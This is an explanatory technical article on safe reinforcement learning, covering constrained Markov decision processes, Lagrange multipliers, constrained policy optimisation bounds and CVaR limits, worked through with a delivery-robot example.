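# Safe reinforcement learning: risk constraints, Lyapunov methods and why their guarantees weaken with neural networks

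## Cost budgets, policies and what a safety guarantee says

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent to earn reward while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. The agent, a program that may control a robot or a vehicle, learns by trying actions and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Outside a simulator, a failed trial can injure someone or wreck equipment. Many of the methods for limiting this harm come with mathematical proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that neural networks often fail to meet, so it matters exactly what each method guarantees.

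The running example is a delivery robot. At each step, the robot is in some state (its position, its speed, what its sensors detect) and chooses an action, such as a setting for its wheels. The action leads to a new state, partly by chance, and earns a number called the reward, which is high when a parcel reaches the door. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and one trip from depot to door is an episode. Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The value function gives the average total discounted reward that the policy will earn starting from each state. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up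 a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

On a small grid, a computer could store the value of every state in a table. A robot with a camera has too many states for that, so designers use function approximation, which replaces the table with a model that has adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network. One network serves as the policy. Another, the critic, estimates the future reward or cost that follows from a state or action. Stochastic gradient training runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, calculates which small change to the parameters would improve the results on that batch, makes the change and repeats, often thousands of times. The batch is a random sample, so each change points in a somewhat wrong direction, and the networks can be badly off in states that the batches rarely contain.

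### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a second number at each step, the cost c, which records harm or danger separately from the reward r. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

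E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce, and d is the cost budget. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. The delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends on an obstacle, such as a flower bed or a person's foot, and its budget is 5 per episode. Costs are not discounted here, so the total is the number of steps spent on obstacles. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) also uses undiscounted costs in its experiments. Discounting would give a late collision less weight than an early one, even though both do the same damage.

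For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy exactly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the unknowns are how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Average reward and average cost are both linear in those frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

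The best policy may have to act at random. Suppose the robot can take either a shortcut, which earns a reward of 10 and spends 8 steps on obstacles, or a detour, which earns 7 and spends 2. Always taking the shortcut exceeds the budget of 5, while always taking the detour leaves some of it unused. Choosing by a fair coin toss before each trip gives an average cost of exactly 5 and an average reward of 8.5, the highest that any feasible policy can achieve. This policy is feasible because the budget limits only the average cost, even though the robot still spends 8 steps on obstacles in half of its trips.

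### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Whether the coin-tossing robot counts as safe depends on what the limit applies to. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts constraints into seven formulations, some limiting averages and some limiting probabilities. Kushwaha and colleagues also cover limits on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of cost in the worst episodes. The table applies the main options to the robot, where C is the total cost of one episode.

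| What the limit covers | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Mean of C at most 5 | Half of all trips cost 8 |
| A probability (chance constraint) | C exceeds 5 in at most 5% of trips | One trip in 20 costs 500 |
| The worst episodes (CVaR) | Mean of C over the worst 5% of trips at most 5 | A few of those worst trips cost more than 5 |
| Every episode | C at most 5 with probability 1 | Five steps on obstacles in every trip |
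| Every state | Cost 0 at every step with probability 1 | Only harm that the cost does not record |

A limit on the average cost also puts some limit on how often bad trips happen. Because cost is never negative, a robot that averages 5 can reach 100 or more on at most 5% of its trips. The chance of touching any obstacle is also no greater than the average number of steps on obstacles per trip. A designer who wants contact on at most 1% of trips could therefore set the average budget to 0.01, which is cautious but sufficient. A budget of 5 doesn't limit the chance of contact in this way, because a probability can't exceed 1.

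A limit on a whole episode can also be turned into a test at each step. In the simplest version, given by Wachi and colleagues, the robot's state includes its remaining budget, and the total cost stays within 5 if and only if no step's cost exceeds what remains. Lyapunov methods use a related idea, proving a property of the whole trajectory with a non-negative function of the state.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they hold. A robot that learns on real pavements can injure people during training, and a proof about the final policy does not protect them. Wachi and colleagues recorded whether each algorithm in their survey has been proven safe during training and after convergence. Of the 18 they list that learn by interaction under a limit on average cost, twelve have neither proof, five are proven safe only after convergence, and one has both proofs.

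Even a guarantee that holds "after convergence" may not cover the final policy. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) analysed a method that uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on the constraints that rise when the agent falls short of a requirement and drop when it does better than required. They proved that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, provided that the weights keep adjusting for as long as it acts. They also gave a counterexample showing that a single policy along the way need not be close to the best one. If an engineer stops adjusting the weights and installs the latest policy in a robot, the guarantee no longer applies.

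The program people run also differs from the algorithm in the proof. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the twelve algorithms without a mark, keeps each update within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move at once. Its proof bounds cost for an idealised form of that update, but the program estimates averages from samples and solves the update approximately. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that existing constrained algorithms often violate their limits substantially during training, and identified critics that underestimate future cost as a key factor. Optimisation tends to aggravate this kind of error because it favours actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

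Finally, a guarantee may depend on something the designer does not have. The linear program needs the transition probabilities. Other methods must start from a baseline policy already known to be feasible. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume bounded rewards, unbiased estimates of long-run performance, and the existence of some policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. They acknowledge that the estimates may be biased in practice and give a more technical version of the theorem for that case. For the robot, the last of these assumptions means that some policy must average strictly less than 5. If the streets are too cluttered for that, the theorem does not apply.

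### Why designers separate cost from reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each step on an obstacle can't replace the budget, even though it is simpler and works with ordinary reinforcement learning, because no penalty makes the coin toss the single best policy. With a penalty of w per step, the shortcut is worth 10 − 8w and the detour 7 − 2w. Below w = 0.5, the robot always takes the shortcut and breaks its budget. Above 0.5, it always takes the detour and gives up reward that the budget allowed. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including mixtures that break the budget.

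Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the same point with an agent that must spend a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of rewards ensures that it learns to do so. The difficulty also arises without random policies. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. The solution lies inside the interval. If a penalty on sin x replaces the constraint, the minimum jumps straight from one end of the interval to the other as the penalty weight passes 1.

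Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a game-like arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With only the first two requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and still performed well. With all three, none of 343 runs succeeded. A finer or smarter search would presumably have found suitable weights, but each attempt requires a full training run.

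Ray and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring constraints to penalties. A designer cannot calculate in advance which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement, and a fixed penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not enforce the requirement during training. A constraint solves the second problem only if the algorithm also satisfies it while learning, and most of the 18 algorithms above have no proof that they do. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints help with accountability, because anyone can check a claim such as "at most 5 steps per trip". Raising that limit to 8 is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

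A penalty can be enough when the requirement is never to fail. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studied deterministic systems that must never enter a set of failure states. It proved that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller both safe, wherever safety is possible, and optimal for the original task, and that any larger penalty works too. This is consistent with the example of the two routes, where a budget of 5 calls for a precise balance rather than a penalty that is merely big enough. The theorem also concerns exact optimal controllers and leaves approximation errors aside, and the paper notes that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. In deep reinforcement learning, a large penalty can make the gradients noisier and the policy overly conservative, as *CSPO* (2026) points out. The argument for a separate cost is therefore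 strongest where the designer tolerates some harm and wants to cap it.

### When the cost function is wrong

If a robot's cost function counts only the steps it spends on obstacles, the robot can force cyclists to swerve all day at zero cost and still satisfy the condition in every row of the table. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning therefore argue that it merely moves the problem, because designers who used to write bad reward functions will now write bad cost functions.

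Ray and colleagues raised this objection themselves and replied that techniques for learning a reward function from human data can learn a cost function just as well. They also conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't makes the safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product can keep its rule against striking people, even though its old assembly reward is of little use.

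Later work supports the claim that learned constraints transfer. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anwar, Malik and colleagues learned constraints from demonstrations by an agent that obeyed them, then successfully applied those constraints to agents with different bodies or rewards. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot that had learned to avoid a group of cups still avoided them when given new starting points and goals.

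The learned cost may be wrong. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) found that constraints learned from demonstrations typically forbid everything the expert happened not to do. Using demonstrations from several tasks reduced this problem. Costs learned from human comparisons can be too low, which makes unsafe behaviour look acceptable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) examined the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn judgements of the form "this episode was better than that one" into numbers. The model ranks episodes well, but checking a budget also requires knowing how large each episode's cost is. A robot that has hit one thing is likely to be in trouble for the next several steps, so a few episodes have very high costs. The standard model tends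 to miss this long tail, and the average cost then appears to be within budget when it is not. Li and colleagues changed the training objective to raise the estimated cost of unsafe episodes, and report a closer match with the true requirements.

A small example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows that a faulty cost model can completely disable a safety method. An agent with a budget of zero chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and an unsafe one with reward 1 and cost 1. Its learned model predicts zero cost for both. Real violations keep raising the weight on cost without limit, but the weight multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. The measured costs reveal this failure, but they would not reveal a hazard that the designer left out of the cost function, as with the cyclists. Ray and colleagues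 therefore give good reasons to keep cost separate and to learn it from people, but every guarantee is still relative to the cost function that somebody chose or learned.

### What proofs, experiments and formal verification can establish

A proof covers every environment that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. It can also explain why a method works. It guarantees nothing where an assumption fails, and the size of the violation does not always indicate how much of the conclusion still holds.

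Experiments test the actual program, with all its approximations, but only on a sample of trips. If the robot completes 300 trips without exceeding its budget, an engineer can be 95% confident that it would exceed the budget on fewer than about 1% of similar trips. But a failure that happens once in 1,000 trips and has a cost of 5,000 would by itself use up the whole average budget of 5, and a 300-trip test would miss it about three times in four. These figures also apply only to streets like those in the test.

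Formal verification uses software to prove a mathematical statement about a particular trained network, for example that a quantity decreases at every state in a given region. The proof applies to the network that will run on the robot and covers infinitely many states, while an experiment samples only a few. However, it relies on a mathematical model of the robot's motion, so if the model assumes dry pavement, the result does not extend to rain.

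## Proofs for limits on average cost

The linear program for a small, known CMDP, which Altman's 1999 book sets out, yields the best feasible policy without any approximation. Let x(s,a) be the discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ to the power t. Let ρ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s, and P(s′|s,a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The program is

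$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

The second line requires that visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Every x that satisfies it comes from some policy, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to recover that policy. In state s, the robot chooses action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. For episodes of fixed length, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate set of unknowns for each step.

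For the delivery robot that chooses between a shortcut (reward 10, cost 8) and a detour (reward 7, cost 2), the only unknown is the probability p of taking the shortcut. The average reward is 7 + 3p and the average cost is 2 + 6p, so a budget of 5 allows p to reach 0.5. The program also gives the trade-off between reward and safety. Raising the budget from 5 to 6 lets p rise to 2/3 and increases the average reward from 8.5 to 9, a gain of 0.5 for one more unit of allowed cost.

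The linear program can also be used to show how little randomness the best policy needs. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than conditions. Here there is one condition per state plus one for the budget, and each visited state needs at least one non-zero unknown. With a single budget, the robot therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

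The solution is less convenient than that of an ordinary Markov decision process in two ways. First, it depends on where episodes start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that an ordinary process always has one deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. A budget on average cost removes this guarantee. Suppose half of all trips start from a second depot, where the only route costs 2. The robot can then take the shortcut on every trip from the first depot, because the overall average is (8 + 2)/2 = 5. If the second depot closes, the same policy has an average cost of 8, and the proof that it was feasible no longer applies.

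The other problem is size. There are 8 million unknowns for a robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with 8 headings, 10 speeds and 10 actions. Adding the position of one pedestrian on the same grid raises that to 80 billion. Larger problems need a method that works with sampled episodes and a policy network.

### Lagrange multipliers and the zero duality gap

The oldest such method turns the budget into an adjustable penalty. Write J_r(π) for the average total reward of policy π and J_c(π) for its average total cost. The Lagrangian is

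$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Imagine an opponent who picks λ after seeing the policy, and who wants to make the Lagrangian small. If the policy exceeds its budget, the opponent can drive the value to minus infinity with a huge λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the reward alone. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution of the original problem, with value P\*. Solving for the policy first and λ second is hard, so the method reverses the order:

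$$P^* = \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = D^*.$$

With λ fixed, the inner maximisation on the right is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc. The outer minimisation involves one number per constraint and is convex, so small downhill steps solve it. Each step changes λ by a multiple of the overspend:

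$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where η is a step size. The difference D\* − P\* is the duality gap. If it were large, the method could settle on a λ that had little to do with the original problem, and this was a real worry, because the Lagrangian is not a convex problem in the policy.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that if two policies produce visit counts x₁ and x₂, then for any weighted average of x₁ and x₂, some policy produces it, with the same weighted average of reward and cost. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then implies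 that the gap is zero.

For the robot, the curve rises linearly from a reward of 7 at a budget of 2 to 10 at a budget of 8, then stays flat. At a budget of 5, the inner maximum is the larger of 10 − 3λ (always taking the shortcut) and 7 + 3λ (always taking the detour). This maximum is lowest at λ = 0.5, where it equals 8.5, the reward of the coin toss.

The match depends on the robot being allowed to toss a coin. If it may use only deterministic policies, the best feasible one is the detour, which earns a reward of 7, while D\* is still 8.5. The curve becomes a step, flat at 7 until the budget reaches 8, and the gap is 1.5. Restricting the policy class can therefore reintroduce a gap.

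This loss depends on how closely the neural network can imitate an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every policy, the network has some setting whose action probabilities differ from it by at most κ in total, in every state. The dual value D\* for the network is then below P\* by at most a multiple of κ/(1 − γ). With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5, γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, this bound is 1.5, on a scale where the total discounted reward can reach 100. The loss is small, but the assumption is stronger than it looks. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot represent a policy that steers a robot to the left of a wall half the time and to the right the other half, because it has to use a single bell curve, which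 would be centred on the wall.

A zero duality gap also requires a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the policy must satisfy its limit for a whole range of transition probabilities. The gap in that example is positive unless the range contains only one set of probabilities.

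### Why convergence does not protect the policies on the way

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that, because the duality gap is zero, constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary learning plus a search for the right multipliers. For the robot, it is easy to find the multiplier λ but hard to get a safe policy from that search.

Suppose the multiplier λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.05, and each round of learning finds the best policy for the current λ exactly. The robot takes the shortcut, exceeds its budget by 3, and λ rises to 0.15. It does the same at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. At 0.60 the detour becomes better, the cost falls to 2, and λ drops back to 0.45. From then on the robot alternates between always taking the shortcut and always taking the detour. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.5, but the policies still alternate, and none of them is the coin toss. The cost averages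 5 over many rounds, but this doesn't protect people on the pavement during the first four, when the robot exceeds its budget every time.

The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues is consistent with this because it guarantees a nearly correct value, which does not imply a nearly feasible policy. It assumes that a learning algorithm can maximise the Lagrangian to within a fixed error for every λ, and it bounds the number of updates until the dual value, the inner maximum at the current λ, is close to P\*. At λ = 0.45 the robot's dual value is 8.65, within 2% of the correct 8.5, but its policy exceeds the budget by 60%.

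They tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges, avoiding the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With exact maximisation at each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step instead, it shrank more slowly, though the agent still ended up on the safe bridge. When they forced the agent to treat whole blocks of squares alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. The experiment supports the theorems about the gap, but it did not test safety during training.

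Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that such a method guarantees the constraint only for the policy it converges to. They wanted a guarantee for every policy during training, including when the policy is a neural network.

### How constrained policy optimisation bounds the cost of an update

To keep every policy safe, an algorithm must predict the cost of a new policy π′ before running it, using only data from the current policy π. The starting point is the cost advantage A(s,a). This is the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, minus the expected future cost of following π from the start. A positive advantage means that the action is more dangerous than what π would usually do. An exact identity links the two policies:

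$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A(s,a)\big].$$

Here d^{π′} is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state. Measuring it requires running the new policy, so constrained policy optimisation (CPO) uses the current policy's share, d^π, instead.

This substitution can hide danger. Suppose a robot enters a certain alley on 1% of trips under the current policy and drives carefully there. Under the new policy, it enters the alley on 6% of trips and drives carelessly, which adds a cost of 10 each time. The average cost per trip rises by 0.6, but the estimate based on the current policy's visits is only 0.1, because it accounts for the careless driving but not for the more frequent visits.

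Achiam and colleagues bound the error in two steps. Let ε be the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring the sign. Replacing one set of state shares by the other then changes the average advantage by at most 2ε times the distance between them. (The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and lies between 0 and 1.) The second step bounds the distance between the state shares by γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities. A different action now can put the robot on a different path for all the remaining steps, and the factor grows with the number of steps that matter. Together, these give

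$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\left[A(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right].$$

An algorithm could keep this whole upper bound within the budget at every update. Given exact quantities and a feasible starting policy, it would never break the constraint or lose reward, but it would learn slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a robot with one unit of budget to spare could change its policy by only about 0.0000005 per update in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.

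CPO therefore drops the error term from the constraint and controls it with a trust region. Let Δ_r(π) and Δ_c(π) be the changes in total reward and total cost that the current policy's visits predict for a new policy π. Each is an average advantage, for reward or for cost, divided by 1 − γ. The update is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \Delta_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \Delta_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

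The last condition limits the average KL divergence to δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation between the two policies is then at most √(δ/2). For δ = 0.01 that is 0.07, so on average the new policy can shift at most 7% of its probability to other actions. Substituting √(δ/2) into the bound gives the paper's Proposition 2:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

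The paper's abstract accurately describes the guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The main text later says that the method satisfies the constraints throughout training, but only the slow version does. The excess over the cost limit comes from evaluating the new policy on the states the old policy visits, so more data would not remove it. The implementation used in practice adds further approximations.

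### What the numbers permit

Suppose each step costs at most 1, so the total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Proposition 2 permits the following.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total cost | Excess that Proposition 2 permits | Largest change that the exact identity permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 100 |

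At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound allows a larger budget overrun than any robot could produce. An ε of 0.1 means that, even in the worst state, switching to the new policy for one step changes the expected future cost by only a tenth of a step on an obstacle. This is not a pessimistic assumption, since one wrong turn into a crowded street could easily change that cost by several whole steps.

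The last column follows directly from the exact identity. The average advantage is at most ε in every state, so the new policy's total cost can differ from the old policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), whatever states the new policy visits. If the current policy is feasible, this simple bound is tighter than Proposition 2's in all three rows, because the second step of the proof bounds the distance between state shares by 99 × 0.07, or about 7, when the distance can never exceed 1. At γ = 0.99, the trust region gives a tighter bound than the simple one only if δ is below about 0.00005.

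So Proposition 2 is a poor certificate for a deployed robot. Nobody could compute ε from data anyway, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited. But the result does explain why the substitution works for small updates, because the error then vanishes faster than the predicted change in cost. It also shows that cutting δ to a quarter at least halves the permitted excess if ε does not grow. And because the bound is measured from the budget d rather than from the previous policy's cost, the permitted excesses do not add up over thousands of updates, as long as each update has a solution. A policy that is already well over budget may have no feasible policy within its trust region. CPO then takes a recovery step that only lowers cost, which Proposition 2 does not cover.

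The squared factor matters most for long tasks. Lowering γ shrinks the bound, but it also makes later costs count for less against the budget. Suppose a robot incurs no cost for 200 steps and then spends 20 steps in a flower bed, at a cost of 1 per step. Its discounted cost is about 2.4 at γ = 0.99, which is within a budget of 5, and almost zero at γ = 0.9.

### Bounds that tighten or replace CPO's

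*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) changes the shape of the trust region. Its method, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies by the KL divergence plus β times a barrier term, which grows without limit as the new policy's average cost approaches the budget. Any policy at a finite distance from a safe one therefore also has an average cost within the budget. If a computer could solve each update exactly, training that started with a safe policy would never produce an unsafe one.

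C-TRPO faces the same obstacle as CPO. Its barrier depends on the true cost of the new policy, so the usable version replaces that cost with the same prediction from old data, which brings back an error term. This term has the same form as CPO's, except that δ is reduced by the part of the trust region that the barrier term uses up. The error is therefore smaller, and a larger β reduces it further. But the horizon factor remains. To bring the excess of 140 down to 1.4, the barrier would have to use up 99.99% of the trust region, leaving almost no room for the policy to change.

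Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, their method keeps the policy within its budget throughout training and converges to the best feasible policy. Neither the Lagrangian method nor CPO achieves both. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a model flexible enough to represent every policy, such as a table with adjustable entries for each state and action. They left the effect of finite samples for later work.

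Two papers from January 2026 keep CPO's error term but change the constraint. Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost to the measured one, which in effect lowers the budget by the total artificial cost I. Their bound is d − I plus CPO's excess, so a large enough I would guarantee feasibility. This is practical at γ = 0.9, where it takes 1.3 units of the budget, but at γ = 0.99 it would take 140 units, and no policy could meet the budget that remained. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which uses a quantity's mean and variance to bound the probability of large values. The paper notes that its bound still loosens with the square of the horizon unless δ shrinks to match, and that, like CPO's, it leaves out the error from estimating costs and advantages.

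Removing the horizon factor requires a different definition of cost. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) limits the long-run average cost per step, without discounting, so a collision in the tenth hour counts as much as one in the first minute. CPO's bound becomes meaningless in this setting, where γ approaches 1. *ACPO* replaces the horizon factor with a constant that depends on how quickly the robot's starting point stops affecting where it is likely to be. The constant is larger for a robot that stays for hours in each street than for one that moves quickly through its whole district. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) adds a method for fixed-length episodes, which are closer to the delivery robot's trips, with its own formula for the difference between two policies.

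The new constant depends on a new assumption that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. This assumption is false for a robot that can fall into a canal and stay there.

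## Proofs for limits on rare, large costs

A policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still occasionally incur a very large cost. Suppose that, out of every 100 trips, the delivery robot touches nothing on 95, spends 20 steps on obstacles on each of four, and gets stuck in a café terrace for 120 steps on one. The average cost is (4 × 20 + 120)/100 = 2, which is within the budget of 5, but the average over the worst five trips is 40. A robot that spends 2 steps on obstacles on every trip has the same average cost, so a limit on the average can't distinguish the two.

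### Value at risk, chance constraints and CVaR

Let C be the total cost of a trip and α the tail fraction, the share of trips that count as the worst, here 0.05. (Some papers write 0.95 for the same level.) The value at risk is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ α, is equivalent to a limit on value at risk, VaR_α(C) ≤ d. The café robot has a cost above 5 on exactly 5% of its trips, so it satisfies the chance constraint with d = 5 and α = 0.05. It would still satisfy the constraint if the café trip had a cost of 120,000, because value at risk does not measure how far the worst trips exceed the limit. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends value at risk for tasks with a well-defined failure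 state, such as a collision. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is more informative when the size of the failure matters, because it averages the cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula for CVaR in 2000 that avoids sorting the trips:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Try ν = 10 for the café robot. Four trips exceed 10 by 10 and one exceeds it by 110, so the average excess over all 100 trips is 1.5, and the formula gives 10 + 20 × 1.5 = 40. At ν = 30 it gives 30 + 20 × 0.9 = 48, and at ν = −1 it gives −1 + 20 × 3 = 59. Raising ν by 1 adds 1 to the first term and removes P(C > ν)/α from the second. The two effects balance when exactly a share α of trips exceeds ν, which is true here for any ν from 0 up to 20, and the minimum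 is 40. In general, the value at risk is always one of the minimising values of ν.

Since the formula takes a minimum, every ν gives an upper bound on CVaR. Finding any ν for which the expression is at most d therefore proves that the policy meets the limit. With ν = 0, the bound is the average cost divided by α. A designer could thus keep the worst-5% average from exceeding 5 by limiting the average cost to 0.25, but that would also rule out many policies that satisfy the CVaR limit.

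Tail limits can reduce reward more than a limit on average cost does. Suppose the robot chooses between a shortcut (reward 10, cost 8) and a detour (reward 7, cost 2). With an average cost budget of 5, it can take the shortcut on half of its trips, for an average reward of 8.5. The chance constraint allows the shortcut on only 5% of trips, which lowers the average reward to 7.15. A CVaR limit of 5 allows half of the worst 5% of trips to be shortcuts, or 2.5% of all trips, for an average reward of 7.075.

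The argument for a zero duality gap relied on mixing policies, so it also fails for CVaR. Suppose one policy costs 5 on every trip and another costs 100 on one trip in 400 and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 5, but a robot that chooses between them by coin toss has a CVaR of about 7.4. A mixture of two feasible policies can therefore be infeasible. A chance constraint doesn't have this problem, because the coin toss averages the two policies' probabilities of an expensive trip.

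### A Lagrangian for the worst episodes

Chow and colleagues combined the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a Lagrange multiplier. They minimise a cost, but with a reward to maximise, their Lagrangian becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\nu,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big] - d\Big).$$

The algorithm changes the policy and ν to raise this quantity, and λ to lower it.

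A policy based only on the robot's current surroundings can't control the tail well. If ν is 20, a robot that has already spent 20 steps on obstacles needs to be more careful at the next corner than one that has touched nothing. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an optimal policy needs only the time step, the current state and the cost accumulated so far. They therefore add a variable s to the state, which starts at ν and decreases by the cost of each step. (With discounting, the update also divides s by γ at each step to keep it on the same scale as the costs still to come.) If s is negative when the trip ends, the robot incurs a final cost of λ/α times the shortfall. A robot that starts with ν = 20 and spends 25 steps on obstacles ends with s = −5 and a final cost of 100λ. For fixed ν and λ, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and a critic can learn its values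 in the usual way.

The simpler of their two kinds of algorithm is a policy-gradient method, which updates only after complete episodes. Each round runs a batch of trips with the current policy and then makes three changes:

- It raises ν if more than a share α of the trips cost at least ν, and lowers ν if fewer do.
- It changes the policy's parameters to make trips with a high score more likely, where a trip's score is its reward minus (λ/α)(C − ν)⁺.
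- It raises λ if the estimated CVaR exceeds d, and lowers λ if the estimate is below d.

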